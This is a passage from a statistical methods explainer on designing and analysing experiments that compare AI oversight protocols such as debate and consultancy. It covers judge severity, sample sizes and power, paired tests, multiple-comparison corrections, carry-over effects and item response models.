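For Qwen 2.5 7B on 80 general questions, with one answer per question and one judge, the four terms were 0.019, 0.003, 0.019 and 0.947. Almost all the uncertainty came from the last term, the choice of judge. Doubling the number of questions would halve the first three terms but leave the last unchanged.

The remedy is to assign the judges in rotation. The first judge rates the first answer, the second judge rates the second, and so on. Every judge then rates the same share of the answers, so their average differences in severity cancel. This takes no more verdicts than using one judge throughout. The researchers tested each method by repeatedly sampling five verdicts per question.

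| How the judges were assigned | Samples in which the top model differed from the full panel's choice |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer per question | 27% |
| Five answers per question, judges in rotation | 20% |

On the other benchmark, which covers mental health support, a single judge disagreed with the full panel 20% of the time and the other three methods never did.

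Judging by the table, oversight studies may do better to have five judges each read a different transcript on an item than to have all five read the same one. But Zhu and colleagues count only the cost of verdicts, and a three-round debate may cost more to produce than to judge. Rotating judges this way also can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares, and it reproduces the panel's average opinion, which may be wrong.

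### When severity depends on the protocol

In a paired comparison, a judge's severity cancels if it is the same under both protocols. If a harsh judge marks every solution down by 10 points, averages of 60 under consultancy and 70 under debate become 50 and 60, and debate still leads by 10. But if the judge takes off 10 points under consultancy and 4 under debate, debate's lead grows to 16. The scale matters too, as it does for ability, because a severity that is constant in log-odds still changes the size of a protocol's effect in percentage points.

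A judge's severity varies with what it is judging. In Zhu and colleagues' general benchmark, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rated Qwen's answers more than a point below the panel's average, but were much less harsh towards each other. The effect of a prompt can also differ between protocols. The simpler prompt that Elasky and colleagues tried helped their smaller judge much more under consultancy than under debate. Using the same items, judge and prompt under both protocols did not prevent this difference.

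Whether such a shift counts as an error depends on its cause. If a judge becomes stricter because a critic has pointed out flaws, that is part of the effect of debate. If the judge is stricter because debate transcripts are longer, or because one instruction suits consultancy badly, the measured effect may disappear when the format changes. Researchers can check by trying several wordings under each protocol and by comparing transcripts of similar length. They should also report verdicts on correct and wrong answers separately, since a judge who merely becomes stricter will reject more of both.

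## How many questions and judges are needed?

A laboratory that repeats an experiment with new questions and new judges will measure a somewhat different gain each time, even if its answer key is sound and its judges are consistent. The standard error is the typical size of these chance differences, and a gain of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. More verdicts reduce the standard error, but by how much depends on whether they come from new questions, new judges, or the same judges repeating the same questions.

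### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose every judge gives a verdict on every item under both debate and consultancy. For each judge and item, score both verdicts (1 if correct, 0 if not) and subtract the consultancy score from the debate score. If an item is equally hard under both protocols, or a judge equally weak under both, this cancels in the subtraction. The difference that remains has four parts:

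average protocol effect + item's departure + judge's departure + residual.

The item's departure is how much more, or less, debate helps on that item than on average. Its variance is the item-by-protocol variance. The judge's departure works the same way, and the residual covers everything else, such as an unusually good transcript. If the items and judges are random samples and the departures are independent, the variance of the average difference is

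V(item × protocol)/I + V(judge × protocol)/J + V(residual)/n,

where I is the number of items, J the number of judges and n the number of verdict pairs (here I × J). This is the algebra of generalizability theory, applied to a difference between protocols.

In an invented example, the standard deviations are 0.2 for items, 0.1 for judges and 0.5 for the residual. The two protocols then give different results in about 30% of verdict pairs.

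| Items | Judges | Verdict pairs | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.8 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 2.8 |

The first three designs use the same number of verdicts, but the standard error with one judge is more than twice as large as with five. Adding judges helps less and less. With 50 items, the item term alone is 0.2²/50, or 0.0008, so the standard error stays above √0.0008, or 2.8 points, however many judges take part. For a fixed number of verdict pairs, the best ratio of items to judges equals the ratio of the first two variances. That ratio is four here, so the best design for 1,000 pairs has about 63 items and 16 judges.

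People can't judge an item afresh under a second protocol, so each person can instead judge half the items under debate and the other half under consultancy, with the halves swapped for other people. Every item then appears equally often under each protocol, so differences in difficulty still cancel. The formula holds with n equal to half the total number of verdicts, but the residual variance is larger because, for example, one person's knowledge of a particular item no longer cancels.

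The judge term matters only if researchers want to generalise to other judges. A developer who plans to use one particular judge model can drop the term, which cuts the standard error in the first row from 10.1 points to 1.7. The smaller standard error applies only to the protocol's effect with that model.

### Sample sizes for 80% power

The power of an experiment is its chance of finding a statistically significant result when there is a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. In the example above, an experiment with 50 items could not reach 80% power for gains smaller than about eight points, even with unlimited judges.

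If the two protocols have separate, independent verdicts, and p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies, each protocol needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

verdicts. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, this is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24)/0.01, or about 385 verdicts under each protocol.

When the same items appear under both protocols, only discordant items, which the judge gets right under one protocol and wrong under the other, show a difference. If D is the share of discordant items and d is the difference in accuracy, a single judge needs about

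7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

items. The table compares the two designs for a protocol that improves on an accuracy of 70%.

| True gain | Separate items, per protocol | Same items, 30% discordant | Same items, 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 230 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 930 | 620 |
| 3 points | 3,550 | 2,610 | 1,740 |

If verdicts under two protocols were independent and each 70% accurate, one would be right and the other wrong on 42% of items. The share is usually lower because some items are easy under both protocols and others are hard under both, and the lower it is, the more pairing helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Wang (2025) that paired analysis of model evaluations can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

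Kenton and colleagues (2024) used 128 questions per task. If 20% of the items were discordant for a given judge, 128 paired items would give 80% power only for differences of about 11 points or more. An experiment that size would detect a true gain of five points about one time in four. Pooling the five text tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge gives 640 questions, enough to detect a gain of about five points with 80% power.

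Researchers rarely know the share of discordant items in advance, so they need to estimate it from a pilot study or try a range of plausible values. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can also estimate power by simulation. The user specifies the fraction of items on which shared difficulty links the two results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting two systems' average scores, the difference between the averages, the standard error of that difference, and the correlation between the systems' scores. Reporting the same figures for two protocols would help others plan later studies.

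### How precise are the published comparisons?

Elasky and colleagues found that debate made no measurable difference in two of the pairings they tested. They calculate that they had 80% power to detect gains of 3.3 points with gpt-oss-20B as the judge and 4.6 points with Qwen3-4B, so they interpret the results as ruling out gains larger than about three to five points, not as showing that debate has no effect. The confidence intervals support this more directly, since they exclude gains above 3.7 points for gpt-oss-20B and 3.1 points for Qwen3-4B.

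To claim that two protocols are practically equivalent, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. Both of these pairings would pass with a limit of five points in either direction, but neither would pass with a limit of three.

The puzzle results are much less precise. The 95% intervals are about 17 points wide for the Gemini pairing and 20 points wide for the Opus pairing, which implies standard errors of about 4.2 and 5.0 points. The experiments had 80% power only for gains of at least about 12 and 14 points. The measured gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points are good evidence that debate helped, but they may overstate the benefit. An estimate had to be above roughly eight points for Gemini and ten for Opus to reach significance. If the true gain were seven points, each experiment would have had a 30% to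 40% chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate would have been too high. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many puzzles, but the benchmark's evaluation set has only 120.

These intervals reflect only the choice of tasks. To estimate roughly the uncertainty about models, we can treat the five gains (14.0, 14.0, 15.7, 1.4 and −0.2 points) as a sample. Their mean is 9.0 points and their standard deviation is 7.7, which gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 19 for the average gain across similar pairings. This is only an illustration, because Elasky and colleagues did not choose the pairings at random and the five gains combine coding problems with puzzles. About seven points of the standard deviation remain after allowing for sampling error within each pairing. With that much variation, detecting an average gain of five points would take about 16 pairings,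 even if researchers could measure each pairing's gain perfectly.

Sampling error also affects the evidence on why debate failed in some pairings. Elasky and colleagues estimated how often judges did their own checking by reviewing 51 to 89 transcripts for each rate, so each rate has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points. For gpt-oss-20B, the drop from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate is far too large to be due to chance. For Qwen3-4B, the drop from 67% to 53% could be due to chance if the two sets of transcripts are treated as independent. The drop is clearer in the versions without rebuttals, from 61% to 25%.

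Carro and colleagues found that people's accuracy improved significantly after debate but not after consultancy. This does not establish that debate was better. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points under one protocol and by 6 under another, each with a standard error of 4. The first rise is significant and the second is not, but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which is not significant.

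Debate led by nine points on final scores in Carro's experiment. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.29 for that lead. Carro and colleagues report the same test for human judges on two versions of debate, one with a final question on the same subject and one with a question on a related subject. Accuracy was 58% in both, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to 13 points. They also compared debate with consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, and found no significant difference.

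For human judges, the other two comparisons of debate with consultancy give smaller p-values, about 0.03 for the 19-point lead in accuracy change and about 0.08 for the 12-point lead after adjusting for the starting mix. Researchers who choose among three such analyses after seeing the results have more than one chance of finding a significant difference, so they should choose one beforehand.

Carro and colleagues did calculate a sample size in advance, but to test whether the protocol's effect depended on people's prior beliefs. Assuming a medium-sized effect, they needed 200 participants across five conditions. A comparison of final scores between groups of 92 and 80 people has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 21 points. Detecting a nine-point difference would take about 490 people in each group.

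### Tests and intervals for paired verdicts

McNemar's test, which Carro and colleagues applied to answers before and after a debate, can also compare verdicts on the same items under two protocols. It treats each changed answer, or each item on which the verdicts differ, as a coin toss. In the debate group, 19 answers changed towards the truth and four changed away from it. The probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.0026. This exact version is somewhat cautious with small counts. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.0015.

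An interval for the size of the change is usually more informative. The Bonett–Price method adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the total, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. The debate counts become 20 and 5 out of 94. The estimated rise is (20 − 5)/94, or 16 points, with a 95% interval of 6 to 26. For consultancy, the same method gives a fall of 2 points, with an interval from a fall of 17 to a rise of 12.

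There is no comparably simple formula for macro-F1, so Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference in macro-F1 between the two protocols on those tasks. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

The bootstrap can be too optimistic with few items. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested it and many other methods in simulations designed to resemble small AI evaluations. Arawjo generated data with a known true difference and recorded how often the nominal 95% intervals contained it. The table shows the basic bootstrap's results for paired right-or-wrong scores. The second row uses random subsets of real benchmark results.

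| Data | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 80 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| Real benchmarks | 83.0% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The synthetic data included deliberately difficult cases, such as ones where nearly every item that separated the two systems favoured the same one. On real benchmark results, bootstrap intervals came close to their nominal 95% coverage from about 80 items, so the warning matters most for smaller or very lopsided experiments. The simulations tested averages, not macro-F1, but they give no strong reason to distrust intervals from 120 puzzles, let alone 976 coding problems.

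For paired right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test and Bonett–Price intervals, which contained the true value at least 90% of the time in every setting tested. The accompanying Python package, evalstats, chooses these methods automatically. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

None of these methods helps if the analysis treats related verdicts as independent. Suppose 385 people each judge one item under debate, and another 385 each judge one under consultancy. If each person judged ten items instead, and the correlation between one person's verdicts was 0.1, the variance for the same number of verdicts would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. To be as precise, the experiment would need about 730 verdicts under each protocol, from 73 people.

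Even a small correlation between verdicts matters when many debates share a topic. Carro and colleagues treat an AI judge's verdicts on different debates as independent, because the correlation within a topic was at most 0.04. But there were about 20 debates on each of the ten topics, so a correlation of 0.04 would raise the variance of the average score by 76% if we regard the topics as a sample from a larger set. The effect on their before-and-after tests may differ, because those depend on the correlation between changes in verdict.

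A bootstrap can allow for such groups by resampling whole questions, with all their verdicts, instead of single verdicts. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of an oversight experiment, a nominal 95% interval would contain the truth only 57% to 76% of the time. Researchers can check their analysis by comparing a protocol with itself, using two fresh sets of transcripts. Across many such comparisons, about 5% should be significant.

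### When experts can mark only some of the answers

All these sample sizes assume an answer key for every item. If a key requires expensive experts, researchers might have them mark some items and let an AI grader mark the rest. Arawjo warns against treating the AI's marks as correct, even if they closely match the experts'. For example, a grader that favours long answers could favour whichever protocol produces them. In simulations with five-point ratings, several common measures of agreement gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect".

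Prediction-powered inference corrects for this. Researchers choose items at random for the experts to mark, estimate the AI grader's error from those items, and remove that error from the overall result. If experts mark m of N items, and ρ is the correlation between their marks and the AI's, the result is about as precise as one based on

m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

expert marks. With 50 expert marks among 1,000 items, a ρ² of 0.4 is worth about 81 expert marks and a ρ² of 0.6 about 116. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert marks for each condition and considers a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

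### Comparing more than two protocols

Comparing every pair of five protocols takes ten tests. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 40%. Tests that share data are not independent, so the actual chance differs from 40%, but it is still above 5%.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with increasingly lenient limits. For the five main comparisons by Elasky and colleagues, the limits are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The three smallest p-values (two below 0.001 and one of 0.003) meet their limits. The fourth, 0.234, exceeds 0.025, so the method stops there and three gains are significant.

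Whether a result is significant also depends on which tests are corrected together. Elasky and colleagues report about 30 comparisons, which they divide into separate groups. If 30 tests were treated as one group under the simpler and stricter Bonferroni correction, each would have a limit of 0.0017, and the Opus gain (p = 0.003) would no longer be significant. Neither grouping is wrong, but researchers should choose one before they see the results. *evalci* corrects across every pair of systems, so users can't correct only for the comparisons they report. It offers Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results instead of the chance of having any.

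Intervals need widening for the same reason. Arawjo demonstrates this with eight prompts for sorting customer-support messages, which make 28 pairs. In repeated samples of 20 messages, someone who picked the highest-scoring prompt would choose an inferior one 43% of the time. Even after a standard widening called the Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals missed the true difference in about 90% of samples. With Bonett–Price intervals and the same correction, this happened in 0.6% of samples.

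With 20 messages, the more cautious method identified the worst prompt as inferior to another in only 3% of samples, compared with 97% with 80 messages. An oversight experiment that compares many protocols on a few dozen items would also seldom reach a conclusion, so researchers with a limited budget may learn more by testing two or three protocols on more items.

### Judges who use more than one protocol

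Having each judge work under several protocols cancels differences in ability between judges, but experience with one protocol may change how a judge behaves under the next. For example, a judge who has watched debaters expose each other's tricks may become more suspicious of a consultant. This carry-over can bias the comparison, and adding more judges won't remove it.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They separate four effects of this advice. Suppose judges who have never seen a debate answer their 21st question correctly 60% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a debate. Judges who have had a debate on all 20 earlier questions answer it correctly 57% of the time alone and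 65% of the time with another debate.

| Effect | Comparison | Size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First debate against never having one | +10 |
| Habituation | Regular debates against a first debate | −5 |
| Global | Regular debates against never having one | +5 |
| Skilling | Losing debates after regular use against never having one | −3 |

If researchers instead gave each judge a debate on a random half of the questions, judges would reach the 21st question after about ten debates. If the changes build up steadily, they would then score 67.5% with a debate and 58.5% without. The measured gain would be nine points, almost twice the five points a developer would get from using debate every time. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design can be biased when people gradually rely too much on the advice, grow tired of it, or learn when to trust it.

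Randomly assigning each judge to a single protocol measures the global effect without this bias but can't separate the other three effects. To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people assistance throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop receiving it at staggered times. They designed this for algorithms that recommend a single decision, and say that the same concerns apply to language models.

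In an oversight experiment, randomly assigning each judge to one protocol and staggering the protocols both require more people, because differences in ability no longer cancel fully. Carro and colleagues avoided carry-over by giving each person a single session, which partly explains why their comparison between protocols is so imprecise. If judges use both protocols, researchers can randomise the order and compare the results from each judge's first protocol with the results from both. AI judges with no memory between verdicts avoid carry-over.

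## What does an item response model of a protocol comparison look like?

The sample-size calculations split a protocol's gain, measured in percentage points, into an average effect, a deviation for each item, a deviation for each judge and a residual. On that scale, the same help looks smaller on very easy and very hard items. An item response model splits the gain in log-odds instead, and adds parameters for the judge's ability, the item's difficulty and the guessing floor.

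The model combines parts that are each well established in education research and adapts them to oversight experiments. No published comparison of oversight protocols appears to have used the full model. The closest are Rahman and colleagues' regression, which leaves out the difficulty of each claim, and Riedl and Weidmann's model, which compares people working with and without AI rather than two protocols.

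### One term at a time

Suppose a judge chooses between two answers to the price question after either a consultancy or a debate. The judge's ability, θ, is 0.5 and the question's difficulty, b, is 1. Under consultancy, the log-odds that the judge works out the answer are θ − b = −0.5, so the judge works it out 38% of the time and otherwise guesses. With a guessing floor of one half, accuracy is 69%.

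The average protocol effect, δ, is what debate adds to the log-odds for a typical judge on a typical item. If δ is 0.8, the log-odds rise to 0.3 and accuracy to 79%.

Debate may help more on some items than on others. On the price question, a debater can work from 100 to 96 and the judge can check every step, so debate might add 0.4 more than usual to the log-odds. This difference is the item's departure, u. The judge's departure, v, is the same kind of difference for a judge, so one who finds debates confusing might gain 0.2 less than most. With both departures included, the log-odds are 0.5 and accuracy is 81%.

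Two debates on the same question can also differ in quality. If the honest debater in this one explains the calculation badly, the transcript term, w, might be −0.3. That brings the log-odds to 0.2 and accuracy to 77%. The full model is

p = c + (d − c) × logistic(θ − b + T × (δ + u + v) + w),

where T is 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy, c is the guessing floor and d is the upper limit on accuracy. The limit falls below 1 when an answer key may be wrong or a question ambiguous. With d at 0.98, the judge's accuracy is 76%.

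Researchers treat the departures u, v and w as random draws from separate normal distributions, each centred on zero. They estimate the variance of each distribution instead of fitting every departure as a separate parameter. The variance of u is the item-by-protocol variance, and the variance of v is the judge-by-protocol variance.

| Term | What it absorbs | What the data must include |
|---|---|---|
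| Ability (θ) | Differences between judges that are the same under both protocols | Several items per judge, with items shared between judges |
| Difficulty (b) | Differences between items that are the same under both protocols | Several judges per item |
| Average effect (δ) | The gain for a typical judge on a typical item | Both protocols, assigned at random or in balance |
| Item's departure (u) | Extra or missing gain on one item | Several verdicts on each item under each protocol |
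| Judge's departure (v) | Extra or missing gain for one judge | Many verdicts from each judge under each protocol |
| Transcript (w) | Luck in how well one debate or consultancy went | Several transcripts per item and protocol, each read by several judges |
| Guessing floor (c) | Correct guesses | Nothing extra, if researchers set it from the number of answers |
| Upper limit (d) | Faulty keys and ambiguous questions | Very able judges; otherwise researchers should screen the items and set d close to 1 |

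If each item has only one debate and one consultancy, researchers can't tell whether the item suits debate or the debate happened to be a good one, and u will include both. The standard error of the average effect will still be right, because both sources of variation average out as researchers add items. But the estimated item-by-protocol variance will be too large.

Leaving out the guessing floor can also inflate that variance, because the same effect then looks smaller on hard items than on easy ones.

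### Treatments that work on some items and not others

Education researchers have the same problem when they test a teaching method. If a course teaches fractions and the exam covers all of fifth-grade mathematics, only the questions on fractions may show a benefit. The average gain across the exam then understates the course's effect on fractions and overstates its effect on everything else.

An **explanatory item response model** estimates a treatment's effect directly from the answers to individual questions. In its simplest form, the treatment raises everyone's ability by the same amount, so its effect on the log-odds is the same for every item. The version for item-level effects adds a departure for each item, which is the u in the oversight model. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, fitted both versions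 to 73 datasets from 46 randomised trials in education, economics and health, with 5.8 million responses in all. (A later version of the paper covers 75 datasets from 48 trials.)

The main change was in the standard errors. A model with one constant effect takes the questions on the test as given. If the effect differs between questions, another test on the same subject would have given another answer, and the standard error should allow for that. If V is the squared standard error from the constant-effect model, σ the standard deviation of the item departures and I the number of items, the corrected standard error is

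√(V + σ²/I).

The correction made almost no difference in some trials, but in the most extreme one it multiplied the standard error by more than four, about the same loss of precision as losing 15 of every 16 participants. Recruiting more participants reduces only V.

The model also predicts the effect on an untested item. The 95% range for that effect is the average effect plus or minus 1.96 × √(squared standard error + σ²). This range was narrow for a Brazilian financial literacy course, so other questions on the subject would probably have shown a similar benefit. It was very wide for an American vocabulary programme, perhaps because the lessons had taught only some of the tested words.

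The range of effects for antidepressants included harm, although the average effect was beneficial. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, analysed 24 trials that used a 17-item rating scale. The standard deviation of the effects on different symptoms was nearly as large as the average effect. The drugs had the largest effect on a group of six items that includes low mood, guilt and anxiety, and accounting for this group explained about half of the variation. In an oversight experiment, researchers could similarly test whether debate helps more on items with a hidden text, or on items where one short calculation gives the answer.

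How misleading the constant-effect model is depends on the design. In *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data*, Lee (2025) simulated trials with 500 people and 20 items, in which the treatment helped on some items, hurt on others and had no effect on average. The intended rate of false positives for an average effect was 5%. The actual rate was 6.3% to 9.1% with the constant-effect model, depending on how informative the test was, and 4.1% to 6.1% with the model that included item departures. More informative tests did not eliminate the constant-effect model's excess false positives.

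Those error rates are only mildly inflated, but in Lee's simulation each person was in one group, so differences in ability between people made up much of the uncertainty. Those differences cancel in a paired oversight experiment, so variation between items makes up a larger share of the remaining uncertainty, and ignoring it inflates error rates more.

Gilbert's formula also gives the amount by which an effect would have to vary between items for a published result to lose significance. The calculation needs only the effect, its standard error and the number of items. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate led consultancy by ten points, with a standard error of about three points if we treat the verdicts as otherwise independent. With 121 claims, the effect would have to vary between claims with a standard deviation of about 45 points before the lead lost significance, which is hard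 to believe.

Carro and colleagues' result is less secure, because their study had only ten topics. Debate's 19-point lead on the change in accuracy would no longer be statistically significant if the effect varied between topics with a standard deviation of only about 12 points. (This assumes the topics came up about equally often in both groups.) Variation of that size would not be surprising, so the result may not carry over to other topics.

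### From verdicts to a prediction

In this invented experiment, four AI judges answer five two-choice items under consultancy and under debate. Each judge gives 2,000 verdicts on each item under each protocol, each on a fresh transcript, so luck in any one transcript averages out. The table shows percent accuracy under consultancy and then under debate. The last column and row give the average gain in log-odds, after allowing for the guessing floor.

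| Item | J1 | J2 | J3 | J4 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 → 93 | 77 → 89 | 73 → 90 | 68 → 86 | 1.35 |
| B | 80 → 87 | 75 → 86 | 70 → 82 | 65 → 81 | 0.98 |
| C | 77 → 86 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 78 | 63 → 74 | 0.80 |
| D | 75 → 80 | 70 → 78 | 66 → 73 | 62 → 72 | 0.64 |
| E | 73 → 74 | 67 → 69 | 63 → 67 | 60 → 64 | 0.27 |
| Average gain | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 0.81 |

1. Convert each accuracy p to the log-odds of working out the answer, log[(p − 0.5) / (1 − p)]. For J3 on item B, 70% becomes −0.41 and 82% becomes 0.58, a gain of 0.98.
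2. Average the 20 gains. The result, 0.81, is the estimate of δ.
3. Measure the noise. After subtracting the item and judge averages, the gains have a leftover variance of 0.014.
4. Estimate the item-by-protocol variance. The five item averages have a variance of 0.161. Each is an average over four judges, so noise accounts for 0.014/4 of this. That leaves 0.157, a standard deviation of 0.40.
5. Do the same for judges. Their averages have a variance of 0.032, of which noise accounts for 0.014/5. That leaves 0.030, a standard deviation of 0.17.
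6. Combine these into a standard error: √(0.157/5 + 0.030/4 + 0.014/20), or 0.20.

The table's 95% intervals use 2.78 standard errors, the usual multiplier for a sample of five items, because 1.96 would make them too narrow. The last column shows what each figure means for a judge who is right 70% of the time under consultancy.

| | Effect of debate in log-odds | Accuracy under debate |
|---|---|---|
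| Best estimate of the average effect | 0.81 | 80% |
| 95% interval for the average effect | 0.26 to 1.36 | 73% to 86% |
| Range for a new judge on a typical item | 0.08 to 1.54 | 71% to 88% |
| Range for a typical judge on a new item | −0.42 to 2.04 | 65% to 92% |
| Range for a new judge on a new item | −0.51 to 2.13 | 64% to 92% |

The accuracy figures hold only for a judge who starts at 70%, so a report that gives the effect in percentage points should also give the starting accuracy.

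Debate raised accuracy in all 20 cells of the data, but under the model it could still lower accuracy by five points on the next item. An analysis that assumed one constant effect would have given a standard error of about 0.03 and an interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.86. That interval describes these judges and these items well, but we can infer almost nothing from it about an item E2. The experiment collected 80,000 verdicts on five items, and a few hundred verdicts on each of several hundred items would have been far more informative.

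Even the wide ranges depend on the assumptions that the five items are a random sample of the items that matter and that the departures follow a bell curve. Five items are too few to check the second assumption.

### Weak judges or easy questions?

In the invented data, the weaker judges gained more from debate, and the gains were larger on easier items. We can see both patterns because the table separates items from judges. If researchers have only each judge's average score, the two patterns can look identical.

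Suppose there is a weak judge (ability −1), a strong judge (ability 1), an easy item (difficulty −1) and a hard item (difficulty 1), with no guessing to keep the numbers simple. In one scenario, debate helps weak judges more, adding 1 to the weak judge's log-odds of a correct answer on each item and 0.3 to the strong judge's. In another, debate helps only on easy items, adding 2 to both judges' log-odds on the easy item and nothing on the hard one.

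| | Consultancy | Debate, if it suits weak judges | Debate, if it suits easy items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, easy item | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Weak judge, hard item | 12% | 27% | 12% |
| **Weak judge, average** | 31% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong judge, easy item | 88% | 91% | 98% |
| Strong judge, hard item | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| **Strong judge, average** | 69% | 74% | 74% |

The averages are the same in both worlds. The weak judge gains 19 points and the strong judge gains five, and converting the averages to log-odds doesn't remove the difference. In the second world, the weak judge gains more only because the strong judge already gets the easy item right most of the time. A developer who concluded that debate is good for weak judges and used it to help them with hard questions would see no improvement.

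Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, proved that summary scores cannot distinguish these two cases, and showed by simulation that a model of the individual answers can. They applied the model to a trial of a second-grade reading programme. The programme had different effects on easy and hard items, which entirely explained why its benefit had seemed to depend on pupils' earlier scores.

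The confusion can go in either direction. In the 73 datasets, Gilbert and colleagues found some treatments that worked best on easy items and others that worked best on hard ones. A programme in Ghana worked best on easy items in all three subjects tested. The more a treatment changed the spread of item difficulties, the more the estimated difference between kinds of people shifted once the model allowed for item-level effects (a correlation of −0.77).

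The same ambiguity affects Elasky and colleagues' finding that a smaller judge gained 14.0 points from debate on coding problems and a larger judge only 3.3. Debate may suit weaker judges, or the critic may mainly catch mistakes on easier problems, which the larger judge would rarely have made anyway. The judges' average scores can't distinguish these explanations, but their verdicts on each problem could help, because both judges read the same transcripts.

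### Fitting the model when verdicts are scarce

The hand calculation worked because every cell had thousands of verdicts. With one verdict per cell, accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so the log-odds are infinite. Statistical software avoids this by fitting the model to all the verdicts at once.

The model uses **partial pooling**, which pulls each item's estimated effect towards the average, more strongly when the item has less data. Suppose the average effect is 0.8, the standard deviation between items is 0.4, and one item's own data give an estimate of 2.0. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.8, it gets a weight of 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.8²), or 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.04. If the standard error is only 0.2, the weight is 0.8 and the pooled estimate is 1.76. Pooling helps keep researchers from reading too much into an item where debate appears very effective because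 of a few lucky verdicts.

The UK AI Security Institute has released software for this kind of analysis, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for AI evaluations in which repeated runs belong to items, items to subjects, and so on. The framework is Bayesian, so the user specifies beforehand how plausible different values are and gets a full distribution for each quantity instead of a single estimate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where standard tests are unreliable.

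HiBayES is compared mainly with t-tests on averages, which are a weak baseline. A bootstrap that follows the structure of the data would be a fairer comparison. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes one for AI agents that operate computer programs. For each program, it resamples the scenarios, then the set-ups within each scenario, then the repeated runs. Resampling only the runs would make the intervals far too narrow, because it treats the scenarios as fixed. An oversight experiment could resample items and then transcripts within items, but it would need to handle judges separately. Each judge sees many items and each item has many judges, so judges aren't nested within items as runs are within scenarios.

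*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared Bayesian models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups, and with two simpler methods that ignore how the data are grouped. The simpler methods gave biased estimates that could lead researchers to see differences between AI models that did not exist. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates varied a good deal with the amount of data. On a benchmark for AI agents, the Bayesian models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

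Stable estimates are useful when each run is expensive, but they can still be inaccurate. Partial pooling makes estimates steadier by design, and a method that ignored the data and always returned the same number would be perfectly stable. With few items or judges, the estimates also depend on what researchers assume about the spread of effects, so they should repeat the analysis with different assumptions and report how much the results change.

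They should also try the model on simulated data from their own planned design, where they know the true effect. Lee's software, IRTsimrel, generates such data with a chosen level of information about ability. In Lee's simulations with a constant effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, trials of the same size detected the effect 47% of the time at the lowest level of information and 72% at the highest.

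### What can go wrong with the model

Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, simulated an experiment in which a treatment raised everyone's hidden trait by exactly 2, and a hierarchical item response model recovered the effect. When they let the effect vary from person to person, with the same average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the model's estimates were substantially biased.

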